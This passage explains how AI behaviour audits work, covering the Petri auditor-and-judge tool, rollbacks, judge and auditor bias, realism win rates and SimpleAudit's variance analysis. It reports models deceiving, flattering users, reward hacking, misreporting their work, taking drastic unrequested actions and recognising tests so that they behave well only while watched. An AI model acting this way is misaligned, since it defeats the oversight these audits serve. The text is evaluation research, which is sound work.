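An experiment could separate the effect of earlier answers on the examinee's replies from their effect on the judge's marks by asking the same question after different histories. The examinee would first make a mistake in a short interview. The next question would have to make sense after any history and not quote an earlier answer. The examinee would answer it in four separate conversations: with no history, after its own answers, after its own answers with the mistake corrected, and after another model's answers to the same questions with a comparable mistake. The judge would mark each reply twice, once on its own and once with the transcript.

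The scores below are invented.

| History before the question | Reply marked alone | Reply marked with transcript |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 |
| Own answers | 62 | 57 |
| Own answers, corrected | 68 | 69 |
| Another model's answers | 63 | 58 |

Here the mistake lowers the examinee's score by 6 points when the judge sees only the reply (68 − 62) and by 12 when it sees the transcript (69 − 57). Half of the 12-point drop therefore comes from a worse reply and half from the judge seeing the mistake. Another model's mistake lowers the score nearly as much as the examinee's own.

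Correcting a faulty answer can teach the examinee how to answer later questions. If the corrected answer shows how to count divisors and the next question asks for the divisors of another number, the examinee can copy the method. Its score then rises because it was taught the method, rather than because its earlier mistake no longer affects it. Replacing the faulty answer with a neutral word, as Li and colleagues did, avoids this problem but also removes anything useful in the answer. Running both versions would give a better idea of the range of scores.

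If two histories lead to different results on a fifth of the questions, the experiment needs about 850 questions to measure the average difference to within three percentage points. Each condition also needs repeat runs, so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for an effect of the history.

With such data, an evaluator could interpret results like Kim and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o did far better on follow-ups after right answers than after wrong ones. That difference combines gaps in the model's knowledge with any harm from having just made a mistake. Even if a mistake harms every model equally, it can affect comparisons because weaker models make more mistakes. At a loss of six points per interview with a mistake, a model that makes mistakes in 20% of its interviews loses 1.2 points on average, and one that makes them in 60% loses 3.6. Live questioning would then overstate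 the difference in what the two models know by 2.4 points.

An evaluator should separately test whether the interviewer's reactions made one examinee's interview harder. The evaluator can record the questions that the live interviewer wrote for examinees A and B, and reword them to stand alone. Both examinees should then answer both sets in new conversations, with a judge that sees one answer at a time. If both score lower on A's questions, the interviewer gave A the harder interview, and comparing their live scores directly would be unfair to A.

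## Petri: AI auditors that test how models behave

The interviews described so far test a model's knowledge and reasoning. Developers also want to know how a model behaves, for instance whether it deceives users, flatters them or takes drastic steps that nobody asked for. Because a model may describe its own behaviour wrongly, the interviewer has to create a situation in which the behaviour could occur and see what the examinee does. Unlike a mathematics test, the situation also has to look real, because an examinee that recognises a test of honesty can behave honestly until the test is over.

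Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates such tests with an interviewer model called an auditor. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that people outside the company would see the results as neutral. The software is now independent of any AI developer, but whoever runs an audit still chooses the auditor and the judge.

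### From seed instruction to score

An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of a situation and the behaviour to look for. One built-in seed asks the auditor to play a user at the start of a manic episode, to see whether the examinee encourages the user's irrational plans. The auditor invents the user, writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) and conducts the conversation. If the examinee has tools, such as a file search or an email program, by default the auditor makes up what they return, and there are no real files or mailboxes.

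The judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy, deception and a general one called "concerning". The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds, 38 dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns. Published results usually convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

The absolute scores mean little because, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), they depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. For example, an examinee might score 1 for deception in half of the audits that give it a reason to deceive, and 0 in all the others. Its average would be 0.03 if 10 of 181 seeds gave it a reason and 0.11 if 40 did, although its behaviour would be the same. Anthropic therefore recommends comparing models with each other, which works as long as the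 rest of the set-up treats them alike.

### Going back and trying again

A Petri auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again with a new system prompt. This is called a rollback, and each version of the conversation is a branch. Only the auditor remembers the abandoned branch. It can use what it learned there, while the examinee can't be influenced by the answers it gave. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), early auditors tended to repeat a refused request, which mostly led to more refusals, so Anthropic changed the auditors' instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks.

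Each added branch gives the examinee another chance to misbehave. An examinee with a 5% chance of misbehaving in any one branch has a 34% chance of doing so at least once in eight independent branches. Petri's standard judge gives one score for all the branches together. If it puts most weight on the worst branch, it will give a much higher score than it would for a single unbroken conversation. That score is closer to the worst behaviour the auditor could find than to the examinee's usual behaviour.

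Examinees also don't get the same number of attempts, because the auditor has most reason to go back and try again when the examinee refuses. Suppose one examinee misbehaves in 10% of branches and another in 50%, and the auditor stops after the first success or after eight branches. The first examinee gets 5.7 attempts on average and the second gets 2. The share of audits with misbehaviour rises to 57% for the first and almost 100% for the second, so a fivefold difference shrinks to less than twofold.

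*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared audits with and without rollbacks. The audits without rollbacks were single conversations of up to 30 turns. In the others, the auditor could roll the conversation back and had to use 235 turns, which produced a median of five to nine branches, depending on the examinee. The judges scored each branch separately. The table shows the "concerning" scores, from 0 to 1, for only the branches that stayed about as close to the seed instruction as the first branch did.

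| Examinee | Single conversation | Highest-scoring branch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Besides rollbacks, longer transcripts could also explain the higher scores. The auditor had so many more turns that even the first branch was typically 3.5 to 6 times as long as the ordinary audit, which gave a judge more to object to. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also gives a result that is too high on average, because the highest score is partly due to luck. When Ahlqvist and colleagues picked the most realistic branch for Sonnet 4.6, it scored 25.8% on the comparisons they had used to pick it, but only 17.6% on comparisons they had held back. They did not hold anything back for the concerning scores. A cleaner test would switch off rollbacks and keep the number of turns the same.

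Later branches also tend to stray from the seed instruction. First branches averaged 0.85 to 0.88 on a 0-to-1 scale of how well the auditor carried it out, while branches from the fourth onwards averaged about 0.43 to 0.52. Some of these later branches were only fragments, and in others the auditor seemed to treat its task as done and started to experiment.

Rollbacks are on by default in Petri, but researchers handle them differently, so two published Petri scores can measure different things. Ahlqvist and colleagues turned rollbacks off for their main experiments. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) left them on and scored only the last branch for realism, since that is usually where the auditor has tried hardest.

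### Comparing auditors

In the pilot study for the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds. To reduce the influence of any one model's biases, it used five models as both auditors and judges: GPT-5 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the 14 models went through 555 audits and received 2,775 scores. Newer models have since replaced all five auditors and judges.

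Anthropic could not identify a best auditor among the five. With an earlier version of the auditor's instructions, o4-mini had brought out much more misaligned behaviour than the others, so a ranking of auditors can depend on their instructions' wording. GPT-5 seemed better than the others at auditing Claude Sonnet models. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the examinee in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. Such faults can affect the examinee's score, because little may happen in an audit that breaks down, and a judge is then likely to find nothing wrong.

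The auditor's ability also limits what an audit can test. A language model cannot reliably imitate the output of a complicated program or a large calculation, and the first version of Petri gave the auditor no way to run code. Anthropic acknowledged when it announced Petri that using current AI systems as auditors puts "some fundamental limits" on the tests. A low score for misbehaviour may therefore mean that the model being tested behaves well or that the auditor could not build a demanding enough situation.

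### Do judges favour their own developer's models?

All five judges scored the same transcripts, so Anthropic could compare their scores directly. GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) lower scores for misaligned behaviour than the other judges did, but its scores for the other models tested were closer to theirs. General leniency can't explain this, since it would have lowered GPT-5's scores for every model.

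Anthropic calls the evidence for bias towards a judge's own family slight, and favouritism is only one explanation. OpenAI's models presumably share some of the company's views on how a model should behave, so GPT-5 may have judged them by the standard they were trained to meet. Or the other judges could have been too harsh. Human scores for the same transcripts would help settle this, though people also disagree about misaligned behaviour. The differences between judges also have to be larger than the ordinary noise in their scores. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.75 to 0.85.

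Averaging over a panel of judges reduces such leniency but still favors developers with more judges on the panel. The pilot had two judges from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google. If every judge scored its own company's models 0.06 too low, the average scores would be 0.024 too low for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, 0.012 too low for models from Google, and unaffected for models from xAI.

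In Petri 2.0, Anthropic used one judge from each of the three companies: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Under the same assumption, models from all three would gain 0.02. This is fairer to the three companies, but other companies' models would still be at a disadvantage. The two auditors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so neither was from Google.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview uses the same design with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the auditors, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were the judges. Each tested model's score is an average over 362 audits, which matches Petri 2.0's 181 seeds run once with each auditor. Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on the safety measures. However, Anthropic tested a significantly earlier version of the model, which was generally weaker than the final one on Anthropic's internal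 measures. Claude models also showed more awareness of being tested than other developers' models, so part of their good results could come from recognising the test.

Anthropic also runs an internal audit, separate from Petri's public version. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the card, the company had previously used a variant of its last leading model as auditor and judge, so that no model would grade itself. For Mythos Preview, it used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found the same trends with either. This is some evidence that Mythos Preview doesn't favour itself, but little evidence against a general bias towards Claude models, which Opus 4.6 would share.

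Anthropic still uses Petri and its internal audit. A later system card includes external comparisons using Petri, and the card for Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour on the internal audit. Small changes between cards are meaningful only if the auditors, judges and seeds stay the same. In the public comparisons, both auditors and all three judges changed between January and April 2026.

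A panel is also optional. Petri takes one auditor and one judge for each run, and the example in Meridian Labs' documentation uses Claude models for both to test an OpenAI model. Someone who copies that example and compares the result with a Claude model's score would have no protection against bias towards Claude.

### What the auditor reads beforehand

An auditor can receive more than a seed instruction. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much such extra material changes the scores. They studied coding assistants and looked for three behaviours:

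- Reward hacking, which here means making a project's automatic checks report success without doing the work.
- Sycophancy, which here means endorsing a faulty code change under pressure from the user.
- Harmful compliance, which here means carrying out a harmful request that comes as part of an ordinary task.

The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the examinees were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The scores are averages from three judges (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3), none from the same model family as an auditor or examinee. Slater and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused too often.

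In one condition, the auditor had only its usual instructions. In another, it could also browse the code of a real, small open-source tool that checks database scripts for security problems. In a third, it could read transcripts of the examinee's answers on a benchmark for a similar behaviour, along with the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. The seed instruction was otherwise the same, and the auditor had up to 60 turns. Each score in the table is an average, nearly always over 20 audits, on Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse.

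| Behaviour | Auditor | Examinee | Nothing extra | Real code | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek | 1.68 | 1.43 | 4.81 |
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Reward hacking | Grok | DeepSeek | 3.85 | 1.78 | 7.02 |
| Reward hacking | Grok | Grok | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek | 5.70 | 4.10 | 7.08 |
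| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok | 3.35 | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| Sycophancy | Grok | DeepSeek | 7.40 | 6.50 | 7.62 |
| Sycophancy | Grok | Grok | 2.35 | 2.80 | 2.40 |

For reward hacking, the material affected scores more than the examinee did. With the same auditor and material, the two examinees never differed by more than 2.05 points, but when Grok audited itself, the average was 1.32 with the real code and 9.07 with the transcripts. Over all four pairs, the transcripts multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 25, and the real code cut those odds to roughly a quarter. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, the real code could not lower the scores much because they were already close to the minimum of 1.

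Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, although individual pairs did change. When GPT-5.6 Sol tested for sycophancy with nothing extra, DeepSeek scored 2.35 points worse than Grok. With the real code, DeepSeek scored 0.90 points better, a gap small enough to be chance, so the clear difference between the two models had disappeared. The results for harmful compliance come only from Grok's audits, because OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from running these tests unless it had the real code. When Grok audited itself for this behaviour, the code lowered its average score from 6.47 to 3.83, while DeepSeek's average barely changed.

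Slater and colleagues repeated the reward-hacking audits, giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract in place of the transcripts, and this reproduced most of the increase in scores. The transcripts evidently helped mainly by showing the auditor what kind of situation to set up, rather than where that examinee was weak. The higher scores therefore come largely from a different test, even though the instruction named the same behaviour.

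Slater and colleagues also tested both kinds of material with five reward-hacking seeds written by Kissane and colleagues, replacing their own single project with the collection of real codebases that Kissane and colleagues had used. The transcripts no longer raised the scores, but real code still lowered them in three of the four pairs. Neither effect was clear when the judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts, as Kissane and colleagues have them do, probably because only large changes show up in such verdicts.

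Real code may lower reward hacking because it makes the audit more realistic. The judges also rated realism, and the code clearly raised that rating only in the two reward-hacking audits that Grok conducted, the same two in which it clearly reduced reward hacking. But realism can't fully explain the differences in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol's audits with transcripts were rated about 7.7 and 7.9 for realism, higher than the 7.5 for Grok's audit of itself with real code, and they brought out far more reward hacking. Slater and colleagues suggest that the code may also restrict the auditor's imagination and push it towards a less suitable situation.

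### Does an auditor favour its own model?

Slater and colleagues' results can also be used to test whether Grok's audits favour Grok. With nothing extra, Grok scored 5.05 points better than DeepSeek on sycophancy when Grok was the auditor and 2.35 points better when GPT-5.6 Sol was, a difference of 2.70 points. The difference was 4.60 points with the real code and 2.81 with the transcripts. Going by the published confidence intervals, the margin of error on the 2.70-point figure is about 1.7 points, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

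The judges came from other companies, so lenient marking by a related model can't explain the difference. It must come from how the auditors conducted the conversations. Grok may apply the kind of pressure that it resists itself, or GPT-5.6 Sol may use an approach that DeepSeek happens to withstand. GPT-5.6 Sol was never an examinee, so these results can't show whether it has a similar advantage in its own audits.

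Grok had no consistent advantage on reward hacking in its own audits. Its position was 0.91 points worse with nothing extra, 0.65 better with the real code and 0.74 worse with the transcripts. The results suggest that an auditor's approach can suit one model more than another, but not that auditors generally favor their own model.

A published figure such as "Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 for reward hacking" therefore depends on the auditor, its instructions and the reading material as well as the tested model. Figures for two models are comparable only if everything else was the same, and even then another auditor might reverse their order. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors in a pilot before choosing one. Their evidence covers only coding tasks and two tested models, and they did not check the judges' scores against human judgments, but the changes in reward hacking are too large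 to dismiss as noise.

### Measuring whether an audit looks real

Early Petri audits contained many signs that they were tests. Some messages carried dates from 2024, which a newer model could recognise as out of place. Anthropic compared the messages auditors wrote as users with those from real users, and found that the auditors asked 5.8 times as many questions per message and used "curious" 233 times as often.

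The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often an examinee says it may be in a test. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to lower this rate by adding realistic detail to the seeds and by adding a filter, a separate model that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. For Claude models, the median reduction was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the filter and 47.3% with both. The filter is off by default in the current version.

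A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The Mythos Preview card describes tests by an external partner in which Opus 4.6 never mentioned that it might be in a test. When the testers asked it to tell real work from imitations, it was right 76% of the time. Anthropic therefore advises caution about good results from such tests.

Kissane and colleagues measure this ability with the realism win rate. A judge sees an audit transcript beside a transcript of real use and has to pick out the audit. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrong. A judge that could not tell the two apart would be wrong half the time, so a win rate of 50% would mean the audits pass as real.

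Giving the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool descriptions and code raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in 50 reward-hacking audits, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, examinee and judge. A separate check tested whether the judge's relationship to the examinee mattered, using Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 as both examinees and judges. Changing the examinee had little effect on the win rate, but changing the judge had a large effect. This check used only one seed and 10 audits per examinee, but it suggests that win rates from different judges are not comparable.

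Some situations look like tests however well the auditor presents them. In a scenario where the examinee learns it will be shut down, the library alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and using both raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests, so an audit about a harmful request can have a low win rate even if every detail is realistic.

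### More computation for each message

Ahlqvist and colleagues made the auditor's messages more realistic by using more computation on each one. The auditor writes a draft, and a second copy of the examinee suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and a copy of the examinee chooses the more realistic version. In the main experiments, four drafts each went through two rounds of this, and the winners then competed until one was left. If each step takes a separate call to a model, every message needs 31 calls instead of one.

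Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor for 149 seeds. In the table, "refined" audits are those that used this procedure.

| Examinee | Realism win rate, ordinary audits (%) | Realism win rate, refined audits (%) | Concerning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | Rose slightly |

Each examinee also judged the realism of its own audits, so the difference between 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 7% for Opus 4.8 may show that Opus 4.8 is better at spotting audits, rather than that its audits were less realistic. All four models could usually tell an audit from real use.

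Revising the same draft repeatedly worked much better than writing several drafts and choosing one. With 16 rounds of revision, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9% to 34%, while choosing among up to eight unrevised drafts barely changed it. This makes sense because each round can remove a specific flaw that the critic has pointed out. But the revised audits also followed their seed instructions less closely, and their score for doing so fell from 0.89 to 0.79. An audit that drifts from its instruction can look more realistic because it no longer tests the intended behavior. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparison using only the seeds where the revised audits followed the instruction about as well as the ordinary ones, and the gains in realism remained.

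The examinees also made fewer remarks about being tested in the refined audits, although GPT-5.5 had rarely made any to begin with. One of the researchers checked this by rating 65 transcripts, nearly all without knowing which kind of audit they came from. Evaluation awareness was lower in the refined audit for 31 seeds, higher for 4 and equal for 17. The researcher rated only transcripts that at least one model judge had flagged, so the check would miss any case that all the judges overlooked.

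The same ratings show how much judges differ in scoring evaluation awareness. When the judges scored all dimensions at once, as Petri's judge normally does, Claude Opus 5's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.76 and GPT-5.4's at 0.16. On average, GPT-5.4 scored 2.8 points too low on the ten-point scale. It was one of the three judges in the Mythos Preview comparison, so the card may understate how often the examinees voiced suspicion. If GPT-5.4 misses such remarks equally often for all examinees, the finding that Claude models show more awareness would still hold.

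### Running the examinee in its real software

Many models now work inside coding software such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which supplies its own system prompt, tools and reminders. An auditor that invents these can easily get them wrong. Petri's add-on Dish runs the examinee inside the real software and gives it the auditor's simulated tool results.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish on 12 coding seeds and 12 rephrased versions of them. The realism win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. For Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it rose by only one or two percentage points, which could be chance. Combining Dish with four rounds of revision gave the highest win rate for every examinee, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

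Dish alone did not reduce how often examinees mentioned being tested, probably because most seeds describe high-stakes situations that rarely occur in ordinary programming. To remove the seeds' influence, the researchers took the opening requests from 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared the results with the original sessions. Even on these everyday tasks, the better of the two methods left the win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and combining them did not reliably help. The simulated surroundings must still contain signs that these models can detect.

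### Does realism change behaviour scores?

In Ahlqvist and colleagues' ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had nearly the same concerning scores on a ten-point scale (0.23 and 0.25, on a subset of 50 seeds). In the refined audits, Sonnet 4.6's score rose by about one point on that subset, while GPT-5.5's fell by 0.43 over all the seeds. An evaluator who used only refined audits would therefore have found Sonnet 4.6 clearly more concerning, a difference that the ordinary audits did not show.

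Refinement changed the audits similarly for every model tested, making them less blunt, more gradual and longer, but the models responded differently. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic actions in crises, and the refined audits no longer contained such crises. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with questionable requests when they came up in normal work. Opus 4.8 more often misreported what it had done in long tasks, and few of its ordinary audits had been long enough for this to happen.

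Some of the score increases could therefore come from longer audits rather than realism. The share of audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8. But longer audits don't raise every model's score. GPT-5.5's share rose the most, from 18% to 72%, and its score fell.

Each tested model helped edit its own test, which also complicates the comparison. GPT-5.5's suggestions mentioned the seed's purpose in only about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and its audits strayed further from their instructions. In a small experiment with ten seeds, using Opus 4.8 as the critic for GPT-5.5's audits largely fixed this. Straying doesn't explain the drop in GPT-5.5's concerning score, which fell by almost the same amount (0.42) on the 92 seeds whose refined audits followed the instructions well. Using the same critic for every model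 would still make comparisons fairer.

In other studies, too, making audits more realistic did not consistently raise or lower misbehavior. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked its tests when the audits became more realistic, whereas real code reduced reward hacking in Grok's audits. In Petri 2.0, several models took fewer unrequested actions once the seeds and the filter had made the audits more realistic. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more routine material, and that some examinees had missed them. An examinee that misses an opportunity can get the same score as one that declines it, so evaluators need to check in the transcripts that the examinee noticed the opportunity.

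## SimpleAudit: how much of a safety score comes from the auditor

A buyer can choose between two models without an exact safety score for each, as long as the difference between the scores comes from the models and not from the auditor or the judge. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried to check this without correct labels to compare the scores with. Their example is a Norwegian public agency that wants to run a language model on its own computers. NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian test datasets, doesn't cover safety, and writing and labelling a new test may cost more than the agency can afford.

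The open-source tool SimpleAudit fixes the scenarios, the auditor, the judge and the settings in advance. For each scenario, the auditor plays a user for a set number of turns, and the judge then grades the transcript from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. The score is the sum of the grades as a percentage of the maximum. If eight scenarios get the grades 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 0 and 0, the sum is 18 out of 32 and the score is 56. Two grades of 3 and six of 2 also give 56, but without any critical failures, so SimpleAudit reports the share of critical failures separately.

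Nobody can say whether 56 is the right score, so Gautam and colleagues set three requirements for a useful score. It has to distinguish a safe model from one known to be less safe, depend more on the examinee than on the auditor or the judge, and become stable over repeated runs.

### A pair of models with a known difference

For the first requirement, the researchers used "abliterated" models, which are altered to remove the internal signal that makes a model refuse. An abliterated model has roughly the same abilities as the original, so a safety score that doesn't differ between the two is probably not measuring safety.

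The study measured the separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run of the unsafe model scores as riskier than a randomly chosen run of the safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if the safe model scores 70, 60 and 45 in three runs and the unsafe one scores 50, 30 and 20, there are nine pairs of runs. The unsafe model scores as safer in only one pair, 45 and 50, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

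The examinees were three Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each in a standard and an abliterated version. Models of the same three sizes, plus one with 122 billion parameters, served as auditors and judges, and were always at least as large as the examinee. Each combination of examinee, auditor and judge went through the same eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and legal matters ten times. This produced 580 scored runs but only 180 separate sets of conversations, because judges of different sizes scored the same transcripts.

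When the largest model was both auditor and judge, the AUROC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes of examinee. It was at least 0.89 for every combination of the two largest models as auditor and judge.

This is an easy test, because removing a model's refusals changes its behaviour far more than products usually differ from each other. In the paper's example of a purchase, two 27-billion-parameter models, Borealis and Gemma 3, scored 43.7 and 37.6, with a standard deviation of about 5 between runs. If the scores are normally distributed across runs, the AUROC for that pair is about 0.81. Abliteration also affects only refusals, so the test can't show whether SimpleAudit detects a model that mistakenly gives bad medical advice.

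Two models that are expected to differ may also turn out to behave alike. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's evaluation tool of the same name by comparing models instructed to show one of ten odd behaviours with uninstructed models. The tool separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model showed about as often as the instructed one.

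### Dividing up the variation

A variance decomposition divides the spread of a set of scores among its sources. In this invented example, three auditors question the same two examinees.

| Examinee | Mild auditor | Strict auditor, even pressure | Strict auditor, uneven pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Q | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| P's lead | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The four scores from the mild auditor and the evenly strict one average 65. P averages 75 and Q averages 55, each 10 points from the overall average. Squaring that distance for each of the four scores and adding the squares gives 400. The two auditors average 70 and 60, each 5 points from the overall average, so the same calculation gives 100. These two sums account for all the variation, so 80% comes from the examinee and 20% from the auditor. P leads by 20 points with either auditor because the strict one lowers both scores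 by 10 points.

The unevenly strict auditor also lowers the average by 10 points, but it takes 20 points off P and none off Q, which erases P's lead. When this auditor is compared with the mild one, the auditor's part of the variation is still 100, even though P no longer leads. The examinee's part falls to 100, and the remaining 100 belongs to neither alone, because the auditor's effect depends on which model it questions.

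Gautam and colleagues report partial η², which divides each source's part of the variation by the sum of that part and the leftover variation. These values are not shares of the whole and needn't add up to 1. In the uneven example, the examinee and the auditor would each get 0.5, although each accounts for a third of the variation. The researchers give no figure for chance. The percentages in the table are their values converted roughly into shares. The conversion is inexact because small auditors never questioned large examinees, so the parts don't add up exactly.

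| Examinees included | Examinee | Auditor | Judge | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and abliterated | 0.52 (38%) | 0.28 (14%) | 0.25 (12%) | (36%) |
| Standard only | 0.86 (50%) | 0.73 (23%) | 0.69 (18%) | (8%) |
| Abliterated only | 0.77 (60%) | 0.39 (11%) | 0.40 (12%) | (18%) |

The examinee has the largest share in every row, so SimpleAudit meets the second requirement. But the size of that share depends on which models the researchers chose. The three standard models range from 4 to 35 billion parameters, and with three more similar models, the auditor and judge would have larger shares.

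Much of the leftover probably comes from auditors and judges that affect standard models differently from abliterated ones. It is about twice as large for the two kinds of model combined as for the abliterated models alone. If it were all chance, combining them should not make it larger than it is for either kind alone.

### Why the auditor's effect does not cancel

When Gautam and colleagues added GPT-5 as an auditor and judge, the auditor's η² rose to 0.39, the judge's fell to 0.18, and the examinee's was 0.46. They conclude that the auditor is the main source of variation left after subtracting one examinee's score from another's.

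These η² values can't establish that by themselves. The calculation gives each auditor a single effect that is the same for all examinees, and that effect cancels when examinees are compared. Any uneven pressure goes into the leftover variation, as in the invented example. How the scores moved is better evidence.

Judges differed mainly in the level of the scores they gave. The 35- and 122-billion-parameter judges were usually within one grade of GPT-5. They passed or marked as minor about 10% of the transcripts that GPT-5 rated critical or highly severe, compared with 4% when GPT-5 graded the same transcripts again. The 4-billion-parameter judge missed 44%, too many for it to be useful for this purpose. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, not with people. In their funding proposal on Manifund, *SimpleAudit*'s developers describe the validity of model judges as "largely unmeasured"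 and plan to have people annotate 500 conversations.

The choice of auditor changed the gaps between examinees' scores. Stronger auditors lowered the scores of standard models, while abliterated models already scored near the bottom of the scale and could not fall much further. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the standard models all scored nearly the same.

This can happen even if the auditor doesn't favour any model. If a strong auditor halves every score, 80 and 60 become 40 and 30, and a 20-point lead shrinks to 10. The order is the same, but with the same noise, detecting the lead takes four times as many runs.

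Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend an auditor about as capable as the models it tests. This makes differences between the models easier to see, but the result applies only to that amount of pressure. An agency that expects determined users should know if two models both fail under a determined questioner, even though the scores no longer separate them. A vendor also has some room to make its own model look good by choosing the auditor. The researchers respond that anyone can rerun the same scenarios with a stronger auditor and publish the result.

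SimpleAudit also recommends using one model as both auditor and judge, mainly to save computation. In peer examination, that arrangement made it impossible to separate the effect of hard questions from the effect of strict marking. SimpleAudit stores its transcripts, so an evaluator can at least have a second judge mark them.

Some decisions depend on a single score, such as when an agency might refuse any model with more than 5% critical failures. There is then no second score to subtract, so the severity of the auditor and judge affects the result in full. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) shows how much score levels can differ between the models doing the scoring. When models from several providers scored the same texts, differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores, averaged over the qualities measured. A 5% limit therefore means little unless the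 agency also names the auditor and the judge.

### Are ten runs enough?

To test the third requirement, Gautam and colleagues averaged smaller sets of their ten runs and compared each average with the average of all ten. For standard models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and the average of nine runs differed by 0.9 points. They conclude that ten runs are enough to determine a score to within about one point.

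But the nine runs are part of the ten, so the two averages have to be close. If the runs are independent and each set contains *k* different ones, the typical distance is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{10}}$$

This is 0.949 for one run and 0.105 for nine, a ninefold drop that any tool would produce, however noisy, and the measured drop, from 8.3 to 0.9, was also about ninefold. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports the same flaw in its own check of reruns and concludes that such a design can't show how many reruns are enough. The distance from the long-run average is more useful, and for ten runs it works out at about 2.8 points. That figure is for a single scenario, and the average over a set of scenarios should be steadier.

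The purchasing example shows how much noise remains. It compared Borealis with Gemma 3 on 36 Norwegian scenarios, with five turns and ten runs for each model, and used the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model as both auditor and judge. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis led by 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs was about 5 points, so the margin of error on that lead is 4 to 5 points. Borealis is probably ahead on these scenarios, but its real lead could be between about 1 and 11 points. At 1 billion parameters, its lead was only 0.8 points and could easily be chance.

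Detecting a difference takes far more runs than getting a steady average, as *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) found for audits of the brands that models recommend. At the noise level of the 27-billion-parameter models, an 80% chance of detecting a difference requires about 16 runs of each model if the difference is 5 points, and about 100 if it is 2 points.

Which model looks safer can also depend on the measure. On the scenarios about language, the larger Borealis scored 1.6 points higher than Gemma 3 on average but had critical failures 3.8 percentage points more often. More runs wouldn't settle which measure matters more to the agency, or show whether Borealis would keep its lead under a different auditor, which the researchers did not try in this example.

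### The same requirements for Petri

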